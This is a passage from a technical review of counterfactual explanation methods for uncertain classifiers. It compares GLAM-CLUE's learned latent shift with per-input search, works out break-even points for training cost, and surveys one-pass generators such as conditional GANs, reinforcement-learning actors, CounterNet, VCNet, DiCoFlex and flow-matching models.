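In the earlier example with one-number codes, the uncertain codes are 0 and 1, and the certain training points are 4 and 5. Suppose the classifier's uncertainty is 1 for codes below 2.5 and 0 at 2.5 and above, and the distance weight is 0.2.

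| Method | Where 0 and 1 land | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 and 1 | 1.00 |
| Difference between means | 4 and 5 | 0.80 |
| Trained shift (λ_θ = 0.4) | 3.8 and 4.8 | 0.76 |
| Best single shift | 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Best counterfactual for each input | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.40 |

The trained shift has a cost 0.36 higher than the best separate counterfactuals. Of this gap, 0.26 arises because training aims at points where the classifier is certain instead of minimising the cost, and 0.10 because both codes have to move by the same amount. A flexible mapper that sends every code to 2.5 would remove the whole gap. In practice, a neural network would have to learn where the classifier becomes certain from a limited number of examples, and it would make mistakes on new inputs. Those mistakes result from sharing one mapper across inputs, and they remain even when the mapper is flexible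 enough.

Each part has a different remedy. Training on CLUE's counterfactuals or directly on the cost reduces the first part, which may be why GLAM 2 and 3 did better than GLAM 1. Only a more flexible mapper reduces the second, but the added flexibility can increase the third. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalises worse, and that limiting its capacity helps to prevent overfitting. Cremer and colleagues measured their gaps on training images, so their results for larger encoders don't show whether those encoders generalise worse. Overfitting is probably a greater risk for an uncertainty mapper, which may have few uncertain inputs to train on. A single shift has only 20 numbers to fit, so it is hard to overfit.

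The published GLAM-CLUE results are not enough to measure these three parts. Measuring the first requires a shift trained directly on the cost, and measuring the second requires a neural-network mapper, which Ley and colleagues suggest but do not test. CLUE's cost can be used in place of C*, but it is too high wherever the search stops at a poor local minimum, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

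### Refining the mapper's output

One can also combine a mapper with a search by using the mapper's output as the starting point for a short search. In VAEs, this is called semi-amortised inference: the encoder proposes a distribution for each input, and a few steps of optimisation then improve it. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) and *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) both describe it as a way to reduce the amortisation gap. Cremer and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved training on sparse, high-dimensional data.

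For uncertainty counterfactuals, the search would start from the shifted code and follow the gradient of CLUE's objective 𝓛:

$$z^{(0)}=e(x_0)+\theta,\qquad z^{(t+1)}=z^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\bigl(z^{(t)}\bigr)$$

where η is the step size. The distance term still compares the decoded image with the original x₀, so the search can undo parts of the shift that this input did not need. If the user keeps the best code found along the way, including the starting one, the result can't cost more than the mapper's own. Five steps with 300 sets of classifier weights take 1,500 forward passes and as many backward ones, compared with up to 10,500 of each for a full CLUE search.

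In the one-number example, the trained shift sends the codes to 3.8 and 4.8. Uncertainty is already 0 there, so in a search from these points the distance term pulls both codes back towards 2.5, where the objective is lowest. A search from the original codes would fail, because uncertainty is flat below 2.5 and its gradient there is zero. A real classifier's uncertainty usually changes more gradually, but the mapper could still help by carrying the code across a region where the gradient is weak or misleading.

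The mapper can also start the search in the wrong place. If an ambiguous digit needs 10 pixels' worth of change to become a clear 9 and 25 to become a clear 4, a search that starts from the 4-to-4 mapper's output will probably return a slightly better 4 rather than the closer 9. Starting short searches from the outputs of several mappers would reduce this risk. Unlike GLAM 1, refinement requires a differentiable uncertainty estimate. It also changes each input differently, so the shift no longer describes the whole group exactly.

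Ley and colleagues do not test refinement. They suggest an alternative that takes less computation than refinement, computing the GLAM-CLUE counterfactual and all four baselines and keeping the best. Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, trained a one-pass generator for counterfactuals that change the predicted class. They left measuring its amortisation gap and using refinement to future work. In their main comparisons on tabular data, the generator's counterfactuals changed the prediction as intended at least as often as those of three search methods. But the generator and the searches had different objectives, so this result does not measure the amortisation gap.

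One experiment could measure most of these quantities for GLAM-CLUE. It would run CLUE's search on the same uncertain digits from two starting points, the encoder's code and the mapper's output, and plot the average value of CLUE's objective after each step. Before the first step, the encoder's curve gives the value for plain reconstruction, and the mapper's curve gives the value for GLAM-CLUE. The fall in the mapper's curve would show how much refinement helps. The number of steps the encoder's curve takes to reach the mapper's starting value would show how much searching the mapper saves.

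## When does training once cost less than searching each time?

On average, CLUE takes 4.68 seconds of processor time to explain an uncertain MNIST digit and GLAM-CLUE takes 0.0238 seconds, which Ley and colleagues describe as around 200 times faster. On the credit data, GLAM-CLUE was 186 times faster. Neither figure includes training, which took an average of 17.6 seconds on MNIST.

The simple baselines are about as fast as GLAM-CLUE.

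| Method | Seconds per counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, input space | 0.0236 |
| GLAM-CLUE | 0.0238 |
| Nearest neighbour, latent space | 0.0245 |
| Difference between means, latent space | 0.0262 |
| Difference between means, input space | 0.0306 |
| CLUE | 4.68 |

GLAM-CLUE needs 17.6 seconds of training that the baselines don't, so the only reason to prefer it to them is the quality of its counterfactuals. The five fast methods take similar times, even though one only looks up a stored image and doesn't need the VAE. Most of that time may therefore be spent on a step they all share, perhaps computing the uncertainty of the result.

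### The break-even point

Training pays once it has saved more time than it took. If preparing and training the mapper takes T seconds, a search takes s seconds per input and the mapper takes m seconds per input, the mapper has the lower total when the number of inputs n satisfies

$$n > \frac{T}{s-m}$$

For GLAM 1, the mapper whose targets are real 4s, the break-even point is 17.6 / (4.68 − 0.0238), or about 3.8 inputs. From the fourth input on, training once therefore takes less compute than searching each time.

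GLAM 2 and 3 need a CLUE search for every target before training starts. With k targets, the condition becomes

$$n > \frac{17.6 + 4.68k}{4.68-0.0238} \approx 1.005k + 3.8$$

The mapper takes less computation than searching each time only if it explains more new inputs than the number of searches used to train it. With 100 targets, it starts to save computation at the 105th input.

For the 47 or so digits in the main MNIST comparison, GLAM 1 would take about 19 seconds including training, compared with 220 for CLUE, making it about 12 times faster. GLAM 3, which gave the best counterfactuals, was probably slower than CLUE. MNIST has about six times as many 4s for training as for testing. If uncertain 4s are equally common in both sets, GLAM 3 needed about 280 searches, which would take 22 minutes. The true number may be lower because classifiers tend to be more confident about their training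 data, but GLAM 3 would have saved time only if it needed 43 searches or fewer.

Someone who needs explanations of the uncertain training inputs, for example to look for gaps in the data, would run those searches even without training an explainer, so training is again worthwhile from the fourth new input onward.

The break-even point depends on the difference between the two times per input, so it can change little even when their ratio, the speed-up, falls sharply. Suppose a user refines each of the mapper's outputs with five steps of CLUE's search. If a full search of 35 steps takes 4.68 seconds, the five steps add about 0.7 seconds per input and reduce the speed-up from about 200 to about 7, but the break-even point for GLAM 1 only moves from the fourth input to the fifth.

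### Costs that the speed-up omits

The 17.6 seconds appears to cover only fitting the shift, not sorting the training data into certain and uncertain inputs. Sorting the roughly 6,000 training 4s with all 300 stored sets of weights takes 1.8 million forward passes. A full CLUE search takes 10,500 forward passes and as many backward passes. If forward and backward passes take about the same time, sorting the 4s takes as long as 86 searches, and including it moves the break-even point to about the ninetieth input. Anyone who has already computed these uncertainties for another purpose doesn't need the 1.8 million passes.

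Covering more pairs of groups requires more mappers, and an input of unknown class may need several. The table below assumes that every mapper takes as long to train as the one for 4s, that the targets are real inputs, and that the sorting is already done.

| Mappers trained | Mappers applied per input | Training (seconds) | Time per input (seconds) | Cheaper than CLUE from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
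| 1 | 1 | 17.6 | 0.024 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 176 | 0.024 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 176 | 0.24 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,760 | 2.38 | 766 |

Applying all 100 mappers to every input makes GLAM-CLUE only about twice as fast as CLUE. Limiting the choice to the classifier's few most probable classes would restore most of the speed-up.

Users also have to choose λ_θ, the penalty on the size of the shift. Trying five values multiplies the training time by five and moves the break-even point for one mapper to the 19th input. But CLUE's distance weight needs tuning too, and each value requires new searches. Trying five weights on 20 digits would take 468 seconds, so tuning probably favours the mapper.

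Both methods need a VAE, so its training time doesn't affect this comparison. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes a method that first trains a VAE or a diffusion model, another kind of generative model, and then still searches for each counterfactual, taking at most about 2.5 seconds for each. The VAE's training time puts GLAM-CLUE at a disadvantage only when the alternative needs no generative model, such as finding the nearest neighbour in input space.

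Retraining can take more computation. A new version of the classifier may be uncertain about different inputs, so the user has to sort the data and fit the shifts again. CLUE can search with the new classifier immediately, and its VAE needs retraining only if the inputs themselves have changed. The break-even point therefore has to be calculated separately for each version of the classifier. If a mapper only saves computation from the ninetieth input onward, it never does so for a bank that updates its model every week and requests 50 explanations a week.

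An old explainer may still be useful after a model update. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained explainers that score the importance of each pixel to an image classifier, then applied them to a related classifier. Explanation quality scores fell by 5% to 12%, and three steps of refinement recovered the whole loss in three of four comparisons. But these tests used images that the classifiers labelled correctly, where good classifiers probably rely on similar evidence. Classifiers are more likely to differ on uncertain inputs, so an uncertainty mapper may not transfer as well.

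### How much time the search takes

Duell and colleagues compared AVCG, their one-pass generator of class-changing counterfactuals, with three search methods. The times below are in seconds per counterfactual.

| Dataset | Generator | Fastest search | Slowest search | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.0011 | 0.0102 | 0.0443 | 9 to 40 |
| Breast cancer | 0.0011 | 0.0103 | 0.0862 | 9 to 78 |
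| Heart disease | 0.0011 | 0.0084 | 0.0701 | 8 to 64 |
| Spam email | 0.0011 | 0.0096 | 0.0963 | 9 to 88 |
| MNIST | 0.0013 | 0.0074 | 1.33 | 6 to 1,030 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 1.82 | 1.7 to 1,400 |

The generator takes nearly the same time on every dataset, so the speed-up depends almost entirely on which search it replaces. Duell and colleagues do not report how long the generator took to train. If training took one minute, the generator would save time overall from the 33rd CIFAR-10 image if it replaced the slowest search, but only after about 67,000 images if it replaced the fastest.

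Ratios based on such short times are also unreliable. In a separate comparison on the same tabular datasets, the generator took between 0.0003 and 0.0005 seconds, which would make every speed-up in those rows two to four times larger. The generator's times are more predictable than the search's, however. On the income data, the generator's standard deviation was 0.0001 seconds, while a search averaged 0.017 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.109, so a few searches must have taken far longer than the rest.

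*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) shows how fast a search can be. Over 3,093 requests, the search of Wachter and colleagues averaged 0.0058 seconds, while the slowest of the nine methods averaged 3.9 seconds and hit a 30-second limit 43 times. GLAM-CLUE took 0.0238 seconds, about four times as long as the Wachter search, though on different data and hardware. A mapper that took longer per input than the search it replaced would never make up the time spent training it.

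CLUE would be much faster with a classifier that needs less computation. An ensemble of ten networks, for example, would need one-thirtieth of the passes. If passes through the classifier account for all of CLUE's time, a search would then take about 0.16 seconds. Fitting the shift doesn't use the classifier, so it would still take 17.6 seconds, and training would save time only after 110 to 135 inputs.

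A faster search can also remove much of the reason to train an explainer. In the census example from Chuang and colleagues, SHEAR, which like SHAP computes each explanation separately, took 0.0141 seconds per person, compared with 0.99 for SHAP, and had a slightly smaller error. A trained explainer that replaces SHEAR instead of SHAP therefore has to produce about 71 times as many explanations to make up for its training time.

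Training once is also more likely to save time when each input needs several counterfactuals, because search times generally grow with each extra one, whereas some generators can produce several in one pass. *DiCoFlex* (2025) reports that such a generator was orders of magnitude faster than several search methods. The generator trains on labelled data alone and doesn't query the model when producing counterfactuals. If the labels come from the data and not from the model, the generator may not need retraining when the model changes, but the old counterfactuals may no longer be valid for the new model.

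### Comparisons that include training time

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares a one-pass generator with four search methods on 13 datasets, and includes training in the generator's total time. On small test sets (28 to 150 series), training took most of the generator's time, and the searches could be faster overall. On the largest (1,320 to 2,850 series), the generator took the least total time. The break-even point probably lay between these sizes, though the length of the series also affects the time.

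The total appears to leave out the autoencoder, which has to be trained before the generator. Li and colleagues trained autoencoders with four code lengths for each dataset and kept the most accurate. Only one of the four search methods uses an autoencoder, so leaving out its training would favour the generator in the comparison with the other three.

Schinagl and colleagues calculated break-even points for their pixel-importance explainer, which takes about 4.5 hours to train on four GPUs and 0.016 seconds to explain an image. Training saves time after 1,190 explanations if the explainer replaces a method that takes 13.6 seconds per image, and after 19,190 if it replaces one that takes 0.86 seconds. Cutting training to about two hours lowers these numbers to 530 and 8,530. All of these break-even points are based on elapsed time, and using GPU time instead would multiply them by four if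 the other methods run on one GPU. Training never saves time compared with the fastest method they tested, which takes 0.006 seconds per image.

Two other papers describe costs similar to GLAM-CLUE's. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports training runs of 3 to 15 minutes for each split of the data. Its counterfactual generator takes longer to train than its attribution explainer, by a factor that depends on the number of classes. Once trained, the generator is over 100 times faster than the fastest search it was compared with. *Identifying Evidence Subgraphs for Financial Risk Detection* (2025) counts the time spent producing target explanations as well as the training time, and still finds its explainer faster overall than one that handles each input separately. The cost of GLAM 2 and 3 should be counted the same way.

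### Choosing between them

Training once takes less compute than searching each time when each search is slow and one mapper can explain hundreds of inputs before the model changes. This is more likely with large ensembles and Bayesian networks. Searching takes less compute when users need only a few explanations for each version of the model, when each search takes milliseconds, or when the inputs are spread over so many pairs of groups that each mapper would explain only a few.

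A mapper can be worth training even when it doesn't save time overall, because training can run overnight, whereas a search makes someone wait for each explanation. The wait is under five seconds for one MNIST digit, which is fine for a data scientist examining a few cases but could be too long for a system that has to explain thousands of inputs an hour.

Users who don't know how many explanations they will need can start with CLUE and save each input with its counterfactual. If requests keep coming, they can train a mapper like GLAM 3 on these pairs. They will already have run the searches and identified the uncertain inputs, so training adds only about 17.6 seconds per mapper, and each mapper saves time overall from its fourth new input onward. A mapper trained on only a few examples may give worse explanations, and Ley and colleagues do not report how many examples a good mapper needs.

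## How else can a one-pass counterfactual generator be trained?

GLAM-CLUE's mapper applies the same shift to every input in a group. Most other one-pass generators are neural networks that compute a separate change for each input. Researchers have nearly always trained them to change the predicted class rather than to reduce uncertainty.

A counterfactual can change the predicted class and still leave the classifier very unsure. *DiCoFlex* introduces one of these generators and reports the average probability that the classifier gave to the target class on five tabular datasets. For the search of Wachter and colleagues, the average was 0.53 to 0.58. With two classes, a prediction in that range has an entropy of at least 0.98 bits, out of a maximum of 1. For the standard version of DiCoFlex, the average was 0.97 or higher, and a prediction of 0.97 has an entropy of about 0.19 bits. This is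 probably because the search stops soon after the class changes, while DiCoFlex learns from real examples of the target class, many of which the classifier is sure about. A generator can therefore produce confident counterfactuals without being trained to reduce uncertainty.

### Adversarial training

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks with opposing objectives. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A generator usually starts from random noise. Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, instead give it the input x that needs explaining, the classifier's prediction for x and a target prediction y_T. The generator G outputs a counterfactual x′, and training minimises the average of

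$$w_M\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(M(x'),y_T\bigr)+w_1\lVert x-x'\rVert_1+w_D\log\bigl(1-D(x',y_T)\bigr)+w_C\lVert x-G(x')\rVert_1$$

Here M is the classifier, CE is cross-entropy, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x′ is a real example with the target prediction. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises large changes, and the third penalises outputs that the discriminator can recognise as artificial. The last term, called cycle consistency, penalises the generator if it can't turn x′ back into x. This discourages the generator from erasing features unrelated to the class, since it would have to restore them. Training passes the gradient of the first term through the classifier, so the classifier must be differentiable.

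On CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, the generator added or removed smiles and made people look older or younger. Its images had a Fréchet inception distance of 5.76, compared with 96.56 for an earlier generator, the Born Identity Network, which tended to add much the same smile to every face. This distance measures how much a set of images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better, but it does not measure whether each counterfactual resembles its own original.

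A test on heartbeat recordings compared the generator with the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise. The search made smaller changes, averaging 0.45 against the generator's 0.57. But its counterfactuals were further from real heartbeats with the same predicted class, at 0.22 against the generator's 0.096 for normal heartbeats and 0.21 against 0.15 for abnormal ones. Many of its counterfactuals looked more like adversarial perturbations than like heartbeats of the other class.

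For tabular data, Van Looveren and colleagues drop the cycle term and use Gumbel-softmax, which approximates choosing a category while still letting gradients through. Nothing in this version keeps attributes fixed or within a legal range. Some of its counterfactuals for a census dataset changed a person's race, and one reduced a capital gain from 8,614 dollars to −5.

### Reinforcement learning for black-box models

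Some classifiers, such as random forests, have no useful gradients, and others can only be queried. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) trains a generator for these cases using two networks. The actor proposes a counterfactual, and the critic predicts whether the classifier will give it the target class.

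1. Encode the input with an autoencoder whose weights stay fixed.
2. Give the actor this code, the predicted class, the target class and any constraints on the features. The actor outputs a new code.
3. Add some random noise to the new code, so that training explores different changes, and decode it.
4. Force the result to obey the constraints, then query the classifier. The reward is 1 if the classifier returns the target class and 0 otherwise.
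5. Store the attempt, and train the critic on a random batch of stored attempts to predict their rewards.
6. Adjust the actor to raise the critic's predicted reward.

The critic is a neural network, so it supplies the gradients that the classifier can't. The actor minimises

$$-Q(z')+\lambda_s\,d(x,x')+\lambda_c\lVert z'-e(x')\rVert_2^2$$

where z′ is the new code, Q is the critic's predicted reward, d measures the change to the features, and e is the encoder. The last term compares the new code with the code obtained by decoding it and encoding the result. An unrealistic output tends to change its code on the way through, so this term helps to keep outputs realistic.

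Users can fix an attribute or give it a range when they request the explanation. In one example, a 40-year-old man earned less than $50,000 a year. The constraints allowed his age to rise to at most 45 and kept his race, sex and marital status fixed. The generator changed his education from high school to a master's degree and his occupation from sales to white-collar work, which was enough to change the prediction.

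Samoilescu and colleagues tested the method with five kinds of classifier, including random forests and boosted trees. Its average validity was 98% to 99% on four datasets and 87% on a forest cover dataset with seven classes. A much simpler method, which returns the nearest training example that has the target class and obeys the constraints, reached 100% on four datasets and 91% on the fifth. But the generator made smaller changes than this baseline in seven of eight comparisons, and it doesn't need to keep the training data.

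### Training the generator with the classifier

Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, train the classifier and the generator together. An encoder turns each input into a code, a predictor turns the code into a prediction ŷ, and a generator turns the code and the predictor's last internal layer into a counterfactual x′. For an input x with the true label y, coded as 0 or 1, the loss is

$$\lambda_1\bigl(y-\hat y(x)\bigr)^2+\lambda_2\bigl(\hat y(x)-(1-\hat y(x'))\bigr)^2+\lambda_3\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2$$

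The first term makes the predictions accurate, the second makes the counterfactual's prediction the opposite of the original's, and the third keeps the change small. Because the first two terms tend to pull the weights in different directions, each training step updates them twice, once to improve accuracy and once to improve the counterfactuals.

On six tabular datasets, at least 98.7% of CounterNet's counterfactuals changed the prediction. CounterNet's predictive accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of an ordinary classifier's on every dataset. But its generator explains a classifier that adapted to it during training, whereas the competing methods explained an ordinary one. The second update may also have made CounterNet's predictions easier to change.

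*VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to check how much joint training contributes. It combines a classifier with a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive the classifier's predicted probabilities. Training minimises the classifier's error and the usual VAE loss, without producing any counterfactuals. The decoder learns to rebuild each input from its code and its predicted probabilities. To get a counterfactual, the user keeps the code and gives the decoder different probabilities. If the code describes the features unrelated to the class, only the features that determine the class should change.

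| Dataset | Validity, trained together | Validity, classifier trained first |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 100% | 84% |
| Online students (OULAD) | 100% | 74% |
| Home loans (HELOC) | 100% | 77% |
| School students | 96% | 46% |
| Titanic passengers | 92% | 38% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 59% |

Validity fell on every dataset when Guyomard and colleagues trained the classifier first and the VAE afterwards. Accuracy barely changed, so joint training improved the explanations without making the predictions worse. However, joint training isn't an option for someone who needs to explain an existing classifier. In the joint versions, VCNet's counterfactuals were closer than CounterNet's to real examples of their predicted class on all six datasets, but needed larger changes on five.

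### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a reversible network that turns random numbers from a simple distribution into realistic data. *CeFlow* (2023) uses one to generate counterfactuals for tabular data, and attributes its stable results partly to the exact code that a reversible network gives each input. A VAE reconstructs an input only approximately. If a mapper worked in a flow's latent space instead, decoding an unchanged code would return the original input, so any fall in uncertainty would come from the mapper and not from imprecise decoding.

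*DiCoFlex* (2025) trains a flow to model the whole distribution of good counterfactuals for an input. Since nobody has examples of ideal counterfactuals, it uses nearby training examples in their place. For each training input x, it picks a target class y′, finds the K nearest examples to which the classifier gives that class, and draws one of them as x′. Training then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(x'\mid x,y',p,m)$$

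so that the flow gives such examples a high probability. Here m marks the attributes to keep fixed, and p controls how the distance treats small and large changes:

$$d(x,x')=\alpha\sum_j m_j\,|x_j-x'_j|^p+\sum_j(1-m_j)\,|x_j-x'_j|^p$$

A large α makes an example count as distant if it differs in a fixed attribute. A very small p, such as 0.01, makes almost any change to a feature add the same distance, regardless of size, so the nearest examples are those that differ in the fewest features. Training covers various values of p and m, so users can choose among them without retraining. Different random numbers give different counterfactuals for the same input.

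Users can discourage an attribute from changing, but they can't guarantee that it stays fixed. On census data, 83% of the counterfactuals changed age by more than 5% of its range when age was free to change, and 7% still did when the user asked to keep it fixed. DiCoFlex achieved 100% validity on all five of its datasets, which were about income, banking or credit. But the experimenters generated up to 100 candidates for each input where possible and selected 10 using validity alone. Users who want the same reliability have to check the candidates with the classifier.

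### Flow matching

Flow matching learns how to move examples from one group to another. Training pairs an example x₀ from the first group with an example x₁ from the second and picks a random point on the straight line between them:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

where t is between 0 and 1. The network v learns to predict the direction of travel by minimising

$$\lVert v(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert_2^2$$

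To transform a new input, one follows the predicted direction in a series of small steps, or in a single large one.

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, use a single step for tabular data. They pair each input with its ten nearest neighbours in the target class. For categorical features, the network predicts the probabilities of the final categories instead of a direction. A second network, the gate, then decides which changes to apply:

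$$x'=(1-g)\odot x+g\odot F(x)$$

F(x) is the input after all the proposed changes, g contains one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. If F proposes raising a loan applicant's income by £5,000 and her age by six years, a gate of 1 for income and 0 for age changes only her income. The gate's training penalises open gates, large changes and failures to reach the target class. The final explanation rounds each gate to 0 or 1, so a closed gate leaves its feature unchanged. The last stage of training adjusts F while holding the gate fixed, which makes the remaining changes smaller.

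Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compared FlowCF with six other methods on six tabular datasets. FlowCF changed 29% of the numerical features on average, compared with 89% for the next best method. The average size of its numerical changes was also 70% smaller than the next best method's. FlowCF's average validity was 94%, but it fell to 89% on bank-marketing data and 84% on credit data.

These figures leave out categorical features, and FlowCF often changed more of those than its competitors did. On census data, it changed about one of the four numerical features and 3.9 of the eight categorical ones, or 4.9 in total. DiCE, a search that rewards diverse counterfactuals, changed 3.2 in total, although its numerical changes were far larger. On the other three datasets with both kinds of feature, FlowCF changed the fewest features overall.

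*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) applies flow matching directly to image pixels. It uses a VAE only in training, to pair each image with a target-class image that has a similar code. An extra loss penalises the flow if a small step along its predicted direction doesn't lead towards the target class, and the weight of this loss grows as the image approaches its target. One network handles every pair of classes because it takes the original and target classes as inputs, whereas GLAM-CLUE needs a separate shift for each pair. Sevellec and colleagues report that CounterFlow matches or improves on the image quality of existing generators on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with much less computation than methods based on GANs or diffusion models.

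*LeapFactual* (2025) works in a VAE's latent space, with a flow that connects random noise to the codes of each class. It explains an input by running the flow backwards under the original class, which should remove the information about that class, and then forwards under the target class, which adds information about the target class. The classifier doesn't have to be differentiable and can be a group of human annotators. The method may need several round trips, each with a query to the classifier, so it is not strictly a one-pass generator.

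A flow that takes a single step can leave an ambiguous input ambiguous, because the prediction with the lowest squared error at the starting point is the average of the directions to all the paired examples. Suppose an ambiguous digit has a code of 0, and the nearest confident examples are a 7 at −4 and a 9 at 4. The average direction is zero, so the digit would not move. This should be less likely in FlowCF, which has only one target class and an extra loss for reaching it. For uncertainty counterfactuals, one could train a direction for each target class or, as in DiCoFlex, draw one of several possible answers.

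### How the generators compare

The table compares the generators that can handle tabular data.

| Generator | Uses the classifier's gradients | Explains an existing classifier | Several answers per input | Categorical features | Fixed attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | Yes, in training | Yes | Possible, by changing the noise | Gumbel-softmax | No rule |
| Reinforcement-learning actor | No | Yes | Yes, by varying the constraints | Chosen from the allowed categories | Exact, with ranges |
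| CounterNet | Yes, in joint training | No | No | Probabilities for each category | No term in the loss |
| VCNet | Only in joint training | Yes, with lower validity | One for each requested prediction | Most probable category | Left for future work |
| DiCoFlex | No | Yes | Yes, by random sampling | Coded as zeros and ones | Discouraged from changing |
| FlowCF | No, uses those of a trained copy | Yes | No | Most probable category | Exact |

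FlowCF trains a separate network to reproduce the classifier's labels, so it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. But wherever this copy is wrong, the generator can learn changes that don't work on the real classifier, which may be one reason for FlowCF's lower validity on some datasets. The critic in the reinforcement-learning method can also be wrong, but training keeps checking its predictions against the classifier.

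Fixing attributes matters most when the explanation is advice, since people can't change their age. It can do harm when the aim is to explain uncertainty. Fixing the age of the 22-year-old loan applicant in the earlier example would hide the shortage of young borrowers in the training data. A data scientist should let age vary, whereas a doctor deciding what to investigate next would probably fix the patient's age and vary the test results.

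### Changing the target to uncertainty

There appears to be no published test of any of these generators with an uncertainty loss. In principle, one could replace the class loss with the classifier's uncertainty about the output and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[H\bigl(y\mid G(x_n)\bigr)+\lambda_d\,d\bigl(G(x_n),x_n\bigr)+\lambda_r\,R\bigl(G(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

over N uncertain inputs, where R penalises unrealistic outputs. The first two terms are CLUE's cost, with a generator in place of a separate search.

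Both penalties are needed. Without the distance term, the generator could turn every digit into the same clear 4. Without R, it could learn to exploit flaws in the classifier, as a gradient step on the pixels does.

**Adversarial training.** The discriminator could serve as R, but it should learn only from real inputs that the classifier is certain about. Otherwise it would also classify ambiguous digits as realistic. Another option is the generator of Van Looveren and colleagues, which already accepts probabilities as targets. They checked on census data that it could reach targets across the whole range, but their test swapped the two probabilities in each prediction, for example from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves the entropy unchanged. To explain uncertainty, a user would set the target to 1 and 0 or to 0 and 1, and would need to test the generator on uncertain inputs.

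The generator could be trained by **reinforcement learning**, with a reward of minus the entropy, or of 1 whenever the entropy falls below a threshold. The uncertainty estimate would not have to be differentiable, so it could come from disagreement among the trees in a random forest. The distance and consistency terms would already supply both penalties. The drawback is that training needs many queries. Samoilescu and colleagues trained their MNIST generator for 300,000 iterations. If each iteration had to score one batch with 300 sets of classifier weights, training would take 90 million batch passes, compared with 3 million for an ensemble of ten networks.

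**Joint training.** CounterNet's current loss doesn't push the generator to change the most uncertain inputs. If ŷ(x) is 0.5, its opposite is also 0.5, so leaving the input unchanged makes the second and third terms zero. If entropy replaced the second term, the classifier could lower the loss by becoming overconfident everywhere. To prevent this, the uncertainty loss should update only the generator, but that would give up part of the benefit of joint training. CounterNet also trains its classifier on softened labels, between 0.8 and 0.95 for positive examples. A perfectly fitted classifier would therefore output about 0.875 for a clear positive, which has an entropy of 0.54 bits, and the threshold for certainty would have to allow for that.

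VCNet needs less modification. With two classes, it already sets the decoder's target prediction to probabilities of 0 and 1, which is as certain as possible. A user could request certainty in each class and keep the result closer to the original input. With more classes, VCNet swaps the two highest probabilities, for example from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. This leaves the entropy at 1.30 bits, so the user would have to request a probability of 1 for one class instead. Validity fell sharply when Guyomard and colleagues trained the classifier first, so a VCNet trained for an existing classifier may often fail to produce the requested certainty.

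**Flows.** DiCoFlex could draw its training pairs from the nearest examples, of any class, that the classifier is certain about. These targets would be realistic and related to the input, and the rest of the method could stay the same. GLAM-CLUE has already tested such targets, but only with a single shift shared across inputs. A flow could give each input its own change and offer both a 7 and a 9 for an ambiguous digit. A user should still check the classifier's entropy on each output.

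CounterFlow could use the same pairs, with labels for certain and uncertain inputs added to the class labels. FlowCF would also need a copy of the classifier that learns the uncertainty estimates themselves, because a copy trained only on labels can't learn where the members of an ensemble disagree. FlowCF's gate could then show which few features need to change for the classifier to become certain, which GLAM-CLUE's latent shift can't show directly.

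## What changes when the generator is trained against many plausible models?

Model uncertainty also matters for counterfactuals that change the predicted class, because a change that works on one plausible model may fail on another. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would lend to her if she earned £45,000. She finds a job that pays that much and applies again a year later, but the bank has retrained its model, and the new model refuses her.

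During training, AVCG, the one-pass generator from Duell and colleagues, checks each counterfactual against many plausible models instead of one, so that the counterfactual is more likely to work after the model is retrained. AVCG does not explain why a model is uncertain, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of CLUE or GLAM-CLUE.

### Searching against an ensemble

AVCG replaces methods that search separately for each input. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) presents one such method, which looks for realistic and unambiguous counterfactuals. It needs no VAE and judges both qualities by the classifier's own uncertainty. Low epistemic uncertainty suggests that a counterfactual is close to the training data and therefore realistic, and low aleatoric uncertainty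 suggests that it clearly belongs to one class.

Predictive entropy covers both kinds of uncertainty, but the search doesn't need a separate term for it. With an ensemble of M networks and a target class y′, the search lowers the average cross-entropy:

$$\ell(x') = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_m(y'\mid x')$$

The cross-entropy reaches 0 only when every network gives the target class a probability of 1, and predictive entropy is then also 0. Before that, the two can move in opposite directions. If the ensemble gives a loan applicant a 0.05 probability of repaying, raising it to 0.5 lowers the cross-entropy but raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 1. The search has to go well past the point where the class changes, so Schut and colleagues set a minimum average probability for the target class.

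At each step, the search changes only the feature with the largest gradient, by a fixed amount. This tends to keep the number of changed features small. Schut and colleagues adapted the update rule from JSMA, a method for making adversarial examples.

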